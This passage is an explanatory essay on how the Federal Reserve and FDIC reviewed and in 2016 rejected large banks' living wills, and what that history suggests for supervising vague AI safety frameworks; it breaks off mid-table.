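# How US regulators rejected banks' living wills, and what that suggests for vague AI safety frameworks

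## What a living will is and how the law lets regulators reject one

A living will, officially called a resolution plan, is a document in which a bank explains how it could fail and go through bankruptcy without serious damage to the rest of the financial system. US law has required large banks to write them since 2012. Two regulators review the plans. The Federal Reserve Board governs the central bank and supervises the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and takes charge of insured banks that fail. The two agencies may jointly reject a plan as "not credible", as they did with five banks in April 2016.

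The question now also arises for frontier safety frameworks, in which developers of the most capable AI models say how they will identify, test for and limit severe risks. Each developer writes its own framework, much as a bank writes its own living will, and some US states have begun to require one by law. Supervision of these frameworks is new, whereas bank regulators have been reading living wills and arguing with firms about them for more than a decade.

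### Why Congress required the plans

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in September 2008 with no plan for doing so. The unplanned filing reportedly made the firm's collapse more disorderly and the financial crisis worse, according to *Resolution Plans* (2016) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials feared more such failures and put tens of billions of dollars into a few other large institutions. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* describes the agencies' choice at the time as either letting an unprepared firm go bankrupt or giving it government support. Congress required living wills to prevent such costly rescues, according to the Office of Financial Research (2016), a research office in the Treasury.

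A large bank is hard to take through bankruptcy because it is usually a holding company with many subsidiaries, sometimes thousands. Different laws apply when different parts of the group fail. The parent can file under the US Bankruptcy Code, but the FDIC takes over an insured bank, state commissioners take over an insurer, and securities dealers have their own liquidation procedure. Subsidiaries abroad may fall under foreign law. The Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills*, written for Congress in December 2014, reproduced figures showing JPMorgan Chase with about $2.5 trillion in assets and operations in more than 100 countries. Somebody has to work out in advance which parts of such a group must keep running, who will fund them and which can be sold.

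In section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave banks the job of writing their own resolution plans. GAO pointed out that the international standards of 2011 instead expect public authorities to prepare them. The American system is worth comparing with AI frameworks because the regulator judges a plan that the firm wrote.

Section 165(d) at first covered bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets, and Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018. It also covers other financial companies that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, designates for Federal Reserve supervision. Most of the history concerns eight US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. Regulators class all eight as global systemically important banks,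 meaning the disorderly failure of any one could disrupt the wider financial system.

### What a plan has to contain

The statute requires fairly little. A plan must explain how the group protects its insured bank from the risks of its other businesses. It must also describe the group's ownership, assets, liabilities and contracts, and identify its main counterparties and the cross-guarantees tied to its securities. Congress let the agencies jointly require anything else they saw fit.

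They did so in a joint rule, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required* (2011). The most important part of a plan is the strategic analysis, in which the bank explains how it could in practice go through bankruptcy, what assumptions it is making, and what money it would use. The bank must identify its "material entities", the subsidiaries that matter to its critical operations or core business lines, and say how it would keep them funded. It may not assume a government rescue. Its board of directors must approve the plan but need not attest to its accuracy. The goal is a "rapid and orderly resolution", which the rule defines as a bankruptcy that takes a reasonable time and "substantially mitigates" the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. The agencies declined to specify how long a "reasonable" time is, saying that the right period depends on the firm's size, complexity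 and structure.

While the agencies were drafting the rule, commenters disagreed about how specific the plans should be. Some wanted a "principle-based" approach, in which each bank and its supervisors would settle the content over time. Another wanted very specific, operational plans, with practice exercises to test whether the bank was ready. The final rule has something of each. It lists minimum contents at length, but the agencies said they expected the first rounds to involve a continuing dialogue with the banks and did not expect to find the initial plans deficient.

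Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. The public section is an executive summary that names the material entities, describes the main businesses and outlines the resolution strategy. The rule allows it to be "high level in nature" and to draw on information that is already public. The detailed analysis goes into the confidential section, which the agencies expected to withhold largely as trade secrets and supervisory material. An outsider who finds a public section vague therefore cannot tell whether the full plan is vague too. A plan's length is not much of a guide to its quality either. Some early plans ran to tens of thousands of pages, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the agencies still found them inadequate.

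### From submission to forced sales

The banks with the largest nonbank operations had to file first, by July 1, 2012. Other companies followed in 2013, and the 2011 rule called for an updated plan every year. According to the Federal Reserve, the largest and most complex banks now file every other year and the rest file every three years, with some of those submitting abbreviated plans.

Under the 2011 rule, the agencies first had 60 days to check that a plan was complete. If information was missing, they told the bank in writing, and the bank had 30 days to supply it. A plan could pass this check by including all the required material and still be a bad plan.

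The agencies judged a plan's quality afterwards, using a test in the statute that is now part of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*. They may reject a plan if they jointly determine that it "is not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy. They must notify the bank of the plan's deficiencies, and the bank has 90 days to send a revised plan, unless the agencies set a shorter or longer period. In the revised plan, the bank must explain what it has revised, what changes it proposes to its business or corporate structure and by when, and why it believes the new plan is credible.

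At the first review, the agencies have to conclude that the plan fails. Once they do, the burden of persuasion shifts to the bank, and the statute requires it to submit revisions "demonstrating that the plan is credible". A bank whose structure is too complex to take apart may have to propose changing that structure, because a better description of it would not make the bankruptcy more orderly.

The agencies can impose sanctions only if the bank misses the deadline or they jointly decide that the revised plan does not fix the deficiencies. They may then set tougher requirements for the bank or any of its subsidiaries on capital (the owners' funds that absorb losses), leverage (how much the bank may borrow against that capital) or liquidity (cash and assets that it can quickly turn into cash). They may also, or instead, restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations. If two more years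 pass without an adequate plan, they may order the bank to sell particular assets or businesses, but they must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council and find that the sale is necessary for an orderly resolution.

Under section 165(d), a bank can be penalized for failing to fix a poor plan, but not simply for submitting one. The agencies must review the plans and notify a bank once they have found its plan not credible, but the statute provides only that they "may" impose sanctions if the bank fails to fix it. GAO also observed in 2016 that neither the statute nor the rule requires the agencies to decide at each review whether a plan passes the test. The absence of a rejection is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good.

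### A test with its main word undefined

Congress did not say what "credible" means. Some commenters on the draft rule asked the agencies to define "credible plan", while others preferred to let the meaning of key terms develop through supervision. The 2011 rule defines "material entity", "critical operations" and "company", but not "credible", and neither does the current list of definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019). GAO's auditors wrote that the act "provides no direction" on how to decide whether a plan passes, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that this left the agencies considerable discretion.

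The legal test does not mention vagueness or lack of detail, so the agencies cannot reject a plan merely for being vague. They have to be able to say that the missing detail means the plan is not credible, or is unlikely to work in a bankruptcy. But they do not have to identify a required item that the bank left out. They can reject a plan that includes every required item if nobody could carry it out. The bank cannot learn from the statute how much detail is enough, so in practice it has to learn this from the agencies' guidance, which is formally not binding, and from the letters they send after each review.

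### Deficiencies, shortcomings and the need for two votes

In those feedback letters, the agencies sort weaknesses into two grades. They wrote the definitions into their rule in 2019, and these are now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans*. A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies agree "could undermine the feasibility" of the plan, alone or together with other weaknesses. It starts the 90-day clock and can lead to sanctions. A shortcoming is a weakness or gap that "raises questions about the feasibility" of the plan but that the agencies do not both consider a deficiency. If the bank has not satisfactorily explained or fixed a shortcoming by its next plan, the agencies may call it a deficiency.

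The distinction between undermining feasibility and raising questions about it is subtle. For GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), auditors read the agencies' internal papers on 27 plans from ten companies to see how staff made that distinction. They found that staff considered the nature of a weakness, its possible effects and how likely those effects were. Officials told the auditors that senior staff and the two boards relied largely on professional judgement and took the particular company into account.

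The grade also depends on a vote at each agency. Rejecting a plan requires the agreement of both the Federal Reserve's board and the FDIC's board. If one board considers a weakness a deficiency and the other considers it a shortcoming, it counts as a shortcoming. If they disagree on whether it is even a shortcoming, they make no formal finding, though the letter may describe the problem. In 2016, for example, only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible and only the Federal Reserve found against Morgan Stanley's, so both banks received shortcomings and a July 2017 deadline.

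Both agencies must also agree that a bank has failed to cure its deficiencies before they can impose sanctions, so either one can block them by declaring itself satisfied. Once restrictions are in force, however, the 2011 rule keeps them there until both agencies agree that the bank has fixed its plan, so either agency can prolong them.

Requiring two votes presumably guards against a hasty or eccentric rejection, but it also means that regulators can seriously doubt a plan without rejecting it. On September 29, 2026, the agencies released letters on the plans that 15 banking organizations had submitted the previous October (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the agencies doubted the feasibility of American Express's plan but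 issued no formal deficiency to American Express or any of the other 14.

### Three questions a regulator can ask

A law can give a regulator three separate powers over a plan that a firm has written for itself, and it can grant any one of them without the others. A content requirement lets the regulator act if the plan doesn't exist or lacks the contents that the law requires. An adherence duty, which obliges a firm to do what its own document says, lets the regulator act if the firm doesn't follow the plan. An adequacy review lets the regulator judge whether the substance of the plan is good enough.

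The differences are large for a vague document. Suppose a developer's framework promises "appropriate safeguards" against some danger. If the law requires only a description of safeguards, the framework may well comply. But it is hard to say whether the developer has kept the promise, because almost any safeguard could pass as appropriate. A duty to follow one's own plan may even reward vagueness, since an inspector can more easily show that a firm broke its plan if the plan commits it to a specific test by a specific date.

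Bank regulators do ask whether a plan exists and is complete. They cannot normally check whether a bank follows its plan, because a bank carries out its resolution strategy only if it fails, and GAO noted in 2016 that none of the largest companies had yet used its plan to go through bankruptcy. If one did, the plan would not bind the bankruptcy court, and section 165(d) gives private parties no right to sue on the basis of it. The statute gets its force from the third question, whether the plan is good enough. The agencies can reject a complete plan that was filed on time and approved by the bank's directors, and they can impose sanctions if the bank does not improve it.

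## 2012 to 2014: early plans, late feedback and no sanctions

The first group of filers had eleven banking organizations: seven of the eight US global systemically important banks (all but Wells Fargo) and four European ones (Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS). Each filed one plan a year from 2012 to 2014. The agencies criticized the plans, sometimes harshly, but did not jointly reject any of them.

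Sylvia Mayer, a partner at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, said in American Banker's *Banks Living Wills Face First Critical Test* that regulators had informally indicated that no bank would fail the first round. The standard for a good plan was also unclear. Drafts could run to 2,000 pages each, and Mayer recalled someone describing the standard as the "oomph" factor, the noise a plan makes when it lands on a desk.

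On July 3, 2012, the FDIC released summaries of nine of the plans, the Associated Press (2012) reported. The same day, the consumer group Public Citizen complained in *Banks Defy American Taxpayers With Empty Wills* (2012) that they lacked necessary detail. In *Banks Release Weak Living Wills*, The Nation disputed the idea that a failing bank would find a "broad range of buyers" for its assets, since Lehman had looked desperately for buyers and found none. These critics had seen only the public sections, but the agencies, which had the full plans, later complained about similar optimism.

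### The 2013 guidance and its five obstacles

In April 2013 the agencies told the banks what they wanted in the second round, in the FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Guidance for 2013 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions by Domestic Covered Companies*. They had found five obstacles to an orderly bankruptcy in the first plans, and each bank now had to explain how it would deal with them:

- Several insolvency proceedings might compete with each other, under different laws or in different countries.
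- Foreign authorities might hold on to local assets to protect their own creditors, which is known as ring-fencing.
- Affiliates, suppliers or payment systems might stop providing services that the bank needed.
- Trading partners might close out derivatives and other financial contracts in such volume that they disrupted markets.
- Subsidiaries that had to keep operating might run out of cash.

The agencies also limited what a bank could assume. It could not count on unsecured borrowing just before bankruptcy, and it had to assume it would have no more than 30 days to prepare its filing. It had to disclose and justify any assumptions of its own. For each project to remove an obstacle, the agencies wanted a budget, staffing arrangements, milestones and expected completion dates. In an attachment, they asked more detailed questions, such as how the bank would meet its obligations if it lost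 access to any of its top 20 payment, clearing and settlement providers.

The guidance was much more specific than the statute, but it mostly listed subjects for the banks to discuss, without saying what answers would be good enough. The agencies asked for "a sufficient level of detail and analysis" to support each bank's strategy, but did not say how much was sufficient. For example, they told banks to describe what would happen if cash became trapped abroad, but not how much trapped cash would make a plan fail.

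The agencies moved the filing deadline from July to October 2013 to give the banks time to respond.

### The letters of August 2014

The agencies took ten months to reply to the second plans. On August 5, 2014, they sent a letter to each of the 11 banks, which had filed their third plans a month earlier. The letters were confidential, but the Federal Reserve and FDIC summarized them in *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014).

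The regulators acknowledged that the banks had improved their narratives and tried to address the five obstacles, but said many of the plans shared two faults. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners, investors, clearing facilities and regulators would behave. They had also failed "to make, or even to identify" the changes in their structure and practices that an orderly bankruptcy would require. Better writing could fix some of the first fault, but a bank would have to change how it was organized to fix the second.

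The agencies demanded that the next plans, due by July 1, 2015, show "significant progress" on all the weaknesses in the letters, and listed five actions that the banks had to take. GAO's account of the Lehman bankruptcy helps explain why most of them mattered:

- **Simplify the legal structure** and match subsidiaries more sensibly to lines of business. Lehman had organized thousands of entities by product line, and its businesses were scattered across subsidiaries on three continents.
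- **Build a holding company structure that supports resolution.** One strategy is to put only the parent company into bankruptcy while its subsidiaries stay solvent and keep operating.
- **Amend financial contracts** so that trading partners cannot immediately terminate them when the bank enters insolvency proceedings. After Lehman filed, its partners terminated more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.
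- **Keep shared services running**, such as the computer systems that several subsidiaries use. The people winding down Lehman lost access to systems and staff after the sale of its securities dealer.
- **Produce reliable information quickly.** Lehman's records were spread across 2,700 software applications.

The agencies also warned that if a bank did not submit a responsive plan by the 2015 deadline, they expected to use their authority under section 165(d) to find that it did not meet the law's requirements. But "significant progress" was a rather loose standard. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out in a memo that month that the banks did not have to finish fixing everything by July 2015.

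### Why the FDIC's finding had no legal effect

The FDIC's board went further than the joint letters and voted that all 11 plans were not credible, but the Federal Reserve's board did not join it. Jeremiah Norton, an FDIC director who supported the finding, acknowledged in *Determination Regarding 2013 Resolution Plans of Eleven First Wave Covered Companies* (2014) that the vote would not trigger a notice of deficiencies. The 90-day deadline therefore did not apply, and the banks had almost 11 months until their next plans were due.

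The two agencies seem to have mostly agreed about the plans themselves. FDIC officials told GAO that the regulators generally agreed on the facts and findings. The Federal Reserve (2014) also criticized the plans' "optimistic and unrealistic assumptions" and the banks' failure to deal with structural obstacles. It gave two reasons for not declaring the plans deficient. The agencies had said when they issued their 2011 rule that they did not expect to find the initial plans deficient, and they had not yet given the banks joint guidance on the weaknesses of the 2013 plans.

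The second reason is fair to the banks, which had not had a chance to correct those weaknesses. But the agencies decided when to send feedback, so their own delay had become a reason not to enforce the law. A regulator that always comments late could use that reason indefinitely.

The FDIC's finding did attract attention. *Fed, FDIC tell banks their bankruptcy plans ‘are not credible’* (Huddleston, 2014), published in Fortune, attributed the finding to both agencies and said they had asked the banks to resubmit their plans. Neither claim was true in the legal sense, but a bank's executives or investors may still have cared about the headline.

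The same split occurred in the next round, when the FDIC's board found three more banks' 2014 plans not credible and the Federal Reserve's board again declined to do so. Wells Fargo, which had filed its first plan a year after the original 11 banks, got a much friendlier response. The Federal Reserve and FDIC said in *Agencies Jointly Provide Feedback on Wells Fargo's Second Resolution Plan* (2014) that its plan provided a basis for a strategy that "could facilitate" an orderly resolution. But they noted that they had judged the plan under that year's guidance, and they still listed shortcomings. They jointly rejected Wells Fargo's next plan and four other banks' plans in April 2016, so even a fairly encouraging letter was not a reliable sign that a bank's next plan would pass.

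### Hoenig's criticism and the banks' complaint

Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, was the harshest of the regulators. In *Credibility of the 2013 Living Wills Submitted By First Wave Filers*, Hoenig (2014) wrote that, despite running to thousands of pages, the plans offered "no credible or clear path through bankruptcy" without unrealistic assumptions and direct or indirect public support. No bank had shown where it would get the private loans it would need to keep running during bankruptcy. The banks also could not assume that foreign governments would let money leave their countries in a crisis.

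Much of Hoenig's criticism was about the banks themselves rather than their plans. The eight largest US banking firms had assets equal to 65 percent of US GDP. They were leveraged at nearly 22 to 1 on average, against about 12 to 1 for the rest of the industry, and they still depended on types of short-term funding that had proved volatile. If that is why a plan isn't credible, more detail will not help much. The bank would have to become easier to take apart, or hold more capital, before anyone could write a convincing plan for its failure.

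The banks and their lawyers complained that the agencies had not made clear what they wanted. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the August letters were in effect the first company-specific feedback that the 11 banks had received, after they had filed three rounds of plans. Some of the companies that began filing later had received more specific questions and follow-up meetings. Michael Krimminger, a former FDIC general counsel who had joined Cleary Gottlieb, said in Financial Planning's *4 Takeaways From Banks' Terrible 'Living Will' Report Cards* that it was hard to justify difficult decisions without knowing how regulators would view them.

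Hoenig rejected the complaint, arguing that bankruptcy law itself provides guidance and that many of these firms employed experts who prepared restructuring plans for clients around the world. Arthur Murton, who ran the FDIC office responsible for complex financial institutions, told Financial Planning that officials had publicly explained what they expected, including in the 2013 guidance.

Both sides were partly right. In April 2013 the regulators had told the banks to justify their assumptions and to plan how they would remove obstacles, so criticism on those points should not have surprised the banks. But the regulators had given them much less guidance on how far to change their structure. One company told GAO that it did not know what the regulators meant by a "rational and less complex legal structure". Others said that there was more than one way to carry out a resolution and they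 could not tell which the regulators would accept. Nearly all of the eight larger banking companies that discussed the matter with GAO considered credibility a subjective standard that the regulators had not clearly defined.

### The 2016 audit

GAO published its audit of the review process on April 12, 2016. After examining the agencies' internal documents and interviewing 25 companies, its auditors found problems with the timing of the feedback and the secrecy of the criteria.

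The agencies took between five and 13 months, and about nine on average, to send written guidance or feedback on plans filed from 2012 to 2014. Since the banks had to file every year, this left them about three months to revise the plan and obtain their directors' approval. FDIC officials said that internal approval alone could take three months, and eight of the larger companies said that they needed between six months and a year to prepare a plan. The schedule was unworkable, and in 2014 the agencies told the banks to wait until 2015 to use the feedback on their 2013 plans, and gave the 2014 plans only an abbreviated review.

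The delay came mainly from deciding how to respond to the plans, not from reading thousands of pages. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that their teams generally finished their reviews and internal papers in about four months. The agencies then had to decide what to do about fundamental problems that appeared in many of the plans, and how to word the letters. The two agencies also needed some time to agree with each other.

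The auditors also found that the agencies had not disclosed how they decided whether a plan was deficient. The FDIC had recently developed a framework for this, and the Federal Reserve was still working on its own. FDIC officials said their framework asked three questions: whether the plan would work, whether the company could carry it out, and whether the company had made resolution planning part of its corporate governance. The FDIC treated the framework as confidential. The feedback letters were also confidential, so banks could not compare them to work out what the agencies wanted.

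Officials from both agencies defended their approach by saying that reviewing a plan takes expert judgment, because the same weakness can matter far more at one company than at another. GAO replied that the agencies already published their manuals for examining banks, and that publishing even an abbreviated framework would help companies find weaknesses in their own plans. The FDIC's inspector general checked how staff had reviewed eight of the plans from July 2015. The FDIC OIG's *The FDIC’s Resolution Plan Review Process* (2016) concluded that staff had followed the unpublished framework consistently, but did not assess whether the FDIC's conclusions were right.

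GAO recommended that the agencies publish information about their assessment frameworks and give companies more time, for example by requiring plans every two years or allowing at least six months after feedback. It also recommended that they disclose how they chose which smaller companies could file reduced plans. The agencies agreed with all three recommendations and acted on them within months. According to GAO's later record, they published an assessment framework in April 2016 and extended the eight largest US banks' next filing deadline by a year. In June they published the criteria for reduced plans.

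### What the banks changed without a rejection

The banks did respond to the August 2014 letters. GAO read the public sections of the 11 banks' 2015 plans and counted the steps they reported. At least nine banks had taken some action on their legal structure, such as closing or regrouping subsidiaries. At least eight had signed up to an industry protocol that delays the termination of derivatives contracts when a bank fails. At least ten had acted to protect shared services, and at least ten had improved their operational capabilities, for example by tracking collateral better.

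These are the banks' own accounts, and a bank had to take only one step to be counted. The Office of Financial Research compared the public sections that the eight largest US banks filed in 2014 and 2015, and concluded that the banks had reduced neither their complexity nor their interconnectedness. Both findings can be true, since a bank can close or regroup some subsidiaries without becoming much simpler. The gap between them shows why a precise demand is easier to supervise, since anyone can check whether a bank has signed a protocol, but people can argue for years about whether its structure has become "rational and less complex".

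It is hard to say how much the FDIC's finding, which it made alone, contributed to these changes. The two agencies also sent all 11 banks joint letters with specific demands, a deadline and a threat. Some changes also had other causes, such as a separate Federal Reserve rule that required large foreign banks to set up US holding companies. Still, the banks had responded to the 2013 guidance mainly with better explanations, and the agencies said in 2014 that the banks had failed to make the necessary changes. The banks reported many more practical changes after the agencies named the actions they wanted and said when they expected to start rejecting plans.

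The agencies also began talking to the banks more. They met with each of the 11 in September 2014 to discuss the letters, and that December they offered to preview parts of the 2015 plans. In February 2015 they sent written comments on the previews, pointing out assumptions a bank was not allowed to make or had not supported, according to GAO. But staff warned the banks that these comments did not bind the two boards, which would vote on the plans after the banks filed them in July.

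## April 2016: five plans found not credible, and why

On April 13, 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they had jointly rejected five of the plans that the eight largest US banks had filed the previous July. Both boards found the plans of Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon not credible or unlikely to facilitate an orderly resolution. The agencies had never agreed to reject a plan before. They have found no deficiencies in the regular plans these eight banks have filed since. GAO counted none in the plans from 2017 to 2023, and the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) reported none in the 2025 plans.

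The five banks had until October 1, 2016, to fix their deficiencies, almost twice the default 90 days under the agencies' rule. The agencies required only a targeted submission about the deficiencies by then, and postponed the next full plan until July 2017. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016), both boards voted unanimously.

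Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided a joint rejection because the agencies disagreed about their plans. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman's, which was weakest on derivatives and on how the bank estimated its cash needs in bankruptcy. Only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, because of a weakness in the cash position the bank would have going into a resolution. The weaknesses in both plans therefore counted as shortcomings rather than deficiencies. The agencies had to reissue Morgan Stanley's letter because they had mistakenly labelled the bank's weakness a deficiency.

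Citigroup was the only bank whose plan neither agency rejected. Its plan also had shortcomings, but Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, explained in *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans* (2016) that neither agency thought they met the statutory standard for rejection.

### How the agencies read the plans

Each agency reviewed the plans separately. According to GAO, each assigned a "vertical" team of five or six people to every large bank. The team usually spent about two months looking for weaknesses in the bank's plan. "Horizontal" teams spent roughly another two months comparing how several banks handled the same issue. In the 2015 round, for example, the FDIC compared the larger banks' arrangements for getting their directors to act in time. Senior staff checked that the teams were treating banks consistently, and the two agencies reconciled their findings before the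 boards voted.

Horizontal reviews are particularly useful for judging vagueness. It is hard to tell from a single plan how much detail a bank could reasonably have given, but much easier if a similar bank has already given it.

In their assessment framework, which they published with the decisions, the Federal Reserve and FDIC named seven main areas of review:

- Capital: does the bank have enough funds to absorb losses at its material entities, and can it get the funds to them?
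- Liquidity: can it estimate how much cash each material entity would need, and keep that cash where the entity could use it?
- Governance mechanisms: does it have triggers that would make its directors prepare for bankruptcy and file in time? A trigger is a stated condition, usually a number, at which a named body must take a named step.
- Operational capabilities: can it track collateral, produce reliable data on each subsidiary, and keep payments and shared services running?
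- Legal entity rationalization: does it have sensible rules for deciding which subsidiaries it should have, and has it identified parts that it could really sell or close?
- Derivatives and trading activities: has it done enough analysis to support its strategy for shrinking or winding down its trading?
- Responsiveness: has it done what the agencies asked for in earlier feedback?

Responsiveness, unlike the others, concerns a bank's record rather than whether its plan would work. The agencies said that in this round they could find a deficiency merely because a bank had not made "demonstrable progress" on something in their 2014 letters. They could therefore reject a plan partly because the bank had been slow. They judged progress by comparing what the bank had finished by July 2015 with its schedule for finishing everything.

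The framework also probably came closer to defining "credible" than anything else the agencies had published. A bank's assumptions had to be reasonable and "supported with detailed information". The bank had to deal with the main obstacles to its resolution, and its strategy had to be workable in a range of failure scenarios and market conditions.

### The Wells Fargo letter

The agencies objected to vague writing most clearly in their letter to Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) first noted the bank's improvements, such as closing many subsidiaries since it bought Wachovia in 2008. They then identified three deficiencies and told the bank what it had to submit for each by October.

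One deficiency in Wells Fargo's plan was inaccuracy rather than vagueness. The errors were serious enough that Wells Fargo had already had to resubmit its financial information. Among other changes, it had substantially revised its estimate of the liquid assets its main bank would hold when the FDIC took it over. The agencies wrote that the original figures did not support the bank's "failure state", apparently because they showed the bank with too much cash to have failed.

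Wells Fargo had told the agencies that a steering committee, a planning office and its business lines had all contributed to the plan. The errors made the agencies doubt how carefully any of them had reviewed it. So besides correcting the figures, the bank had to set up a quality control process and describe it in detail, including how it would independently verify internal reviews and how senior managers would oversee the work. This requirement addressed the risk that a very specific plan could still be wrong.

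Another deficiency concerned services shared by different parts of the bank. Under Wells Fargo's strategy, a temporary "bridge bank" would take over the failed bank's business, and the FDIC would then split it into regional units and sell them. The agencies welcomed this option. But the buyer of a unit would need the services it shared with the rest of the bank, and Wells Fargo had not finished identifying those services, a task the agencies called a "fundamental first step".

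By October, Wells Fargo had to identify every critical service. It also had to map how and where each one supported its main businesses, critical operations and regional units, and use that map when deciding on its legal structure. The agencies added that it "does not suffice" to state that all critical services were provided "in the bank chain", meaning within the bank and its subsidiaries. Such a statement may be true, but the buyer of a regional unit could not learn from it which systems the unit would lose on the day of the sale. The agencies gave State Street the same warning and put it among the required fixes for both banks, so both knew before they started work that such a statement would not be enough.

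The third deficiency concerned Wells Fargo's legal entity rationalization criteria, its rules for deciding which subsidiaries it should have. The agencies had told Wells Fargo in 2014 to write criteria that would make the bank easier to take apart. In 2016 they said the criteria were not specific enough to clearly lead to a better structure, and that some statements "lack the specificity required for consistent implementation".

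Consistent implementation, meaning that different people would make the same decision under the same rule, is a useful test of vague writing. If a criterion were only "avoid unnecessary complexity", one manager might close a subsidiary, while another might keep it because it saved tax and was therefore necessary. They would have much less room to disagree under a rule to close any subsidiary that has had no customers or employees for a year.

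More precise criteria might still not have been enough, because a precise commitment doesn't constrain a firm much if a looser one can override it. Wells Fargo had also written a set of "Guiding Principles" with a commercial focus, and the agencies worried that people applying them would put everyday business needs ahead of resolution. The bank had no adequate framework for deciding which should take priority.

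Wells Fargo had to write criteria that were "clear, actionable" and would keep the bank easy to take apart as its business and technology changed. It also had to show that it had procedures for applying them. For each regional unit, it had to give detailed information about critical services, key personnel, access to technology and anything else needed for a sale. "Clear" and "actionable" are rather loose words. The agencies left Wells Fargo to decide which subsidiaries it should end up with, and were much more precise about what evidence they wanted.

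### JPMorgan's triggers and sale options

In their letter to JPMorgan, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) identified four deficiencies, two of which show how vague commitments can undermine a whole strategy.

JPMorgan had written "playbooks" describing what its directors would do as the bank approached failure. These listed many actions, but the agencies said the bank had not linked them "to any specific trigger". The playbooks also lacked detail on how information about the bank's condition would reach senior managers and the board.

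Under JPMorgan's strategy, the parent company would pass large amounts of money to its main bank and its securities dealers, then file for bankruptcy alone while they stayed in business and shrank their trading. If the directors acted too late, the subsidiaries might not have enough money left to do this. The plan listed sensible actions but didn't say what would trigger any of them, so it was unclear whether the strategy would work.

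The agencies told JPMorgan to link clearly identified triggers to specific actions. Some triggers had to make staff pass information to senior managers and directors at each stage of distress, and others had to lead to a timely bankruptcy filing. The triggers had to be based on at least capital, liquidity and market conditions. The agencies let JPMorgan set the numbers, but told it to base them on its own forecasts of what it would need after filing.

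JPMorgan was not yet in a good position to choose precise triggers either. The agencies had also found that it lacked adequate models for estimating how much cash its subsidiaries would need before and during bankruptcy. Its daily cash flows for the period after the parent's filing covered only the first three days. A bank that doesn't know how much cash it will need can hardly say how low its cash should fall before it files. Its triggers were therefore vague partly because its models were weak, and better drafting alone could not have fixed them.

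The agencies described the missing model in some detail. JPMorgan had to measure each material entity's liquid assets and subtract the cash likely to flow out over at least 30 days, treating the rest of the group as unrelated companies. Suppose one subsidiary has $5 billion more than it needs and another has $5 billion too little. The group as a whole has enough, but JPMorgan could not assume it would be able to move the surplus, because a foreign regulator might block the transfer. It would need another $5 billion available for the subsidiary that was short.

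The agencies also found JPMorgan's list of businesses it could sell in a crisis too limited, and called its discussion of potential buyers and deal structures "generic". For one possible sale, the bank had adequately analyzed only one obstacle, its contracts with key vendors. It had said it would deal with others, such as regulatory approvals, at the time of the transaction, but a bank in a crisis would have very little time to do so. JPMorgan now had to analyze the full range of obstacles to each sale, identify potential buyers and write a detailed project plan.

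JPMorgan's legal entity criteria were vague in a slightly different way from Wells Fargo's. The agencies objected mainly that many of the criteria gave the bank too much discretion, letting it approve a more complicated structure without considering whether this would make the bank harder to resolve. Even a clearly worded rule does little if the firm can make exceptions whenever it likes.

The remaining deficiency was that JPMorgan had not analyzed how it would shrink its trading portfolios if other firms stopped dealing with its subsidiaries, for example after a credit rating downgrade. The agencies told it to estimate the cost of an orderly wind-down lasting between 12 and 18 months. They attached blank tables for the figures and defined the terms used in them.

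### What counted as a fix

The Federal Reserve and FDIC also gave the other three banks a required fix for each deficiency. Judging by the summaries they published in an appendix to the framework, some fixes were much easier to check than others.

The agencies questioned State Street's assumptions about how much capital it would need. They told it to submit a new projection in which capital stayed at or above an existing numerical standard, the one regulators used to define a "well-capitalized" bank. Anyone with the projection could check whether it met that standard, although evaluating the assumptions behind it would still take judgment.

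Bank of New York Mellon's strategy also relied on a bridge bank, and the agencies had three concerns about its assumptions and supporting analysis. The bank could either resolve all three or present a different strategy and explain how that strategy would be ready by July 2017. It also had to meet the legal-structure deadlines in a project plan it had already given the agencies. This requirement is close to an adherence duty, although it covers the bank's preparations and not the bankruptcy itself.

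Bank of America's triggers were also insufficiently developed, but by October it had to submit only a detailed project plan for its new governance mechanisms. JPMorgan could either amend its playbooks or submit a project plan for amending them. So the agencies were prepared to let two of the banks with vague triggers submit specific plans for defining those triggers later. This was probably sensible where the triggers depended on models the banks were still building, but it also meant that a bank could cure a deficiency before anyone had seen its final triggers.

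### How much of this was about vagueness

The appendix lists 16 deficiencies by heading, with 20 bullet points beneath them. GAO counted 18 in the same five plans, working from the feedback letters. The table below counts the 20 bullets because the agencies sometimes put two faults under one heading. The agencies did not classify the deficiencies by type of fault, so the table groups each bullet by its main complaint, taking into account the required fix and the letters to Wells Fargo and JPMorgan.

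| Main fault | Bullets | Where the agencies found it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague text | 6 | Triggers at Bank of America and JPMorgan; legal entity criteria at JPMorgan, State Street and Wells Fargo; sale options at JPMorgan |
| Missing or inadequate model or capability | 5 | Liquidity models at Bank of America (two bullets), JPMorgan (two) and State Street (one) |
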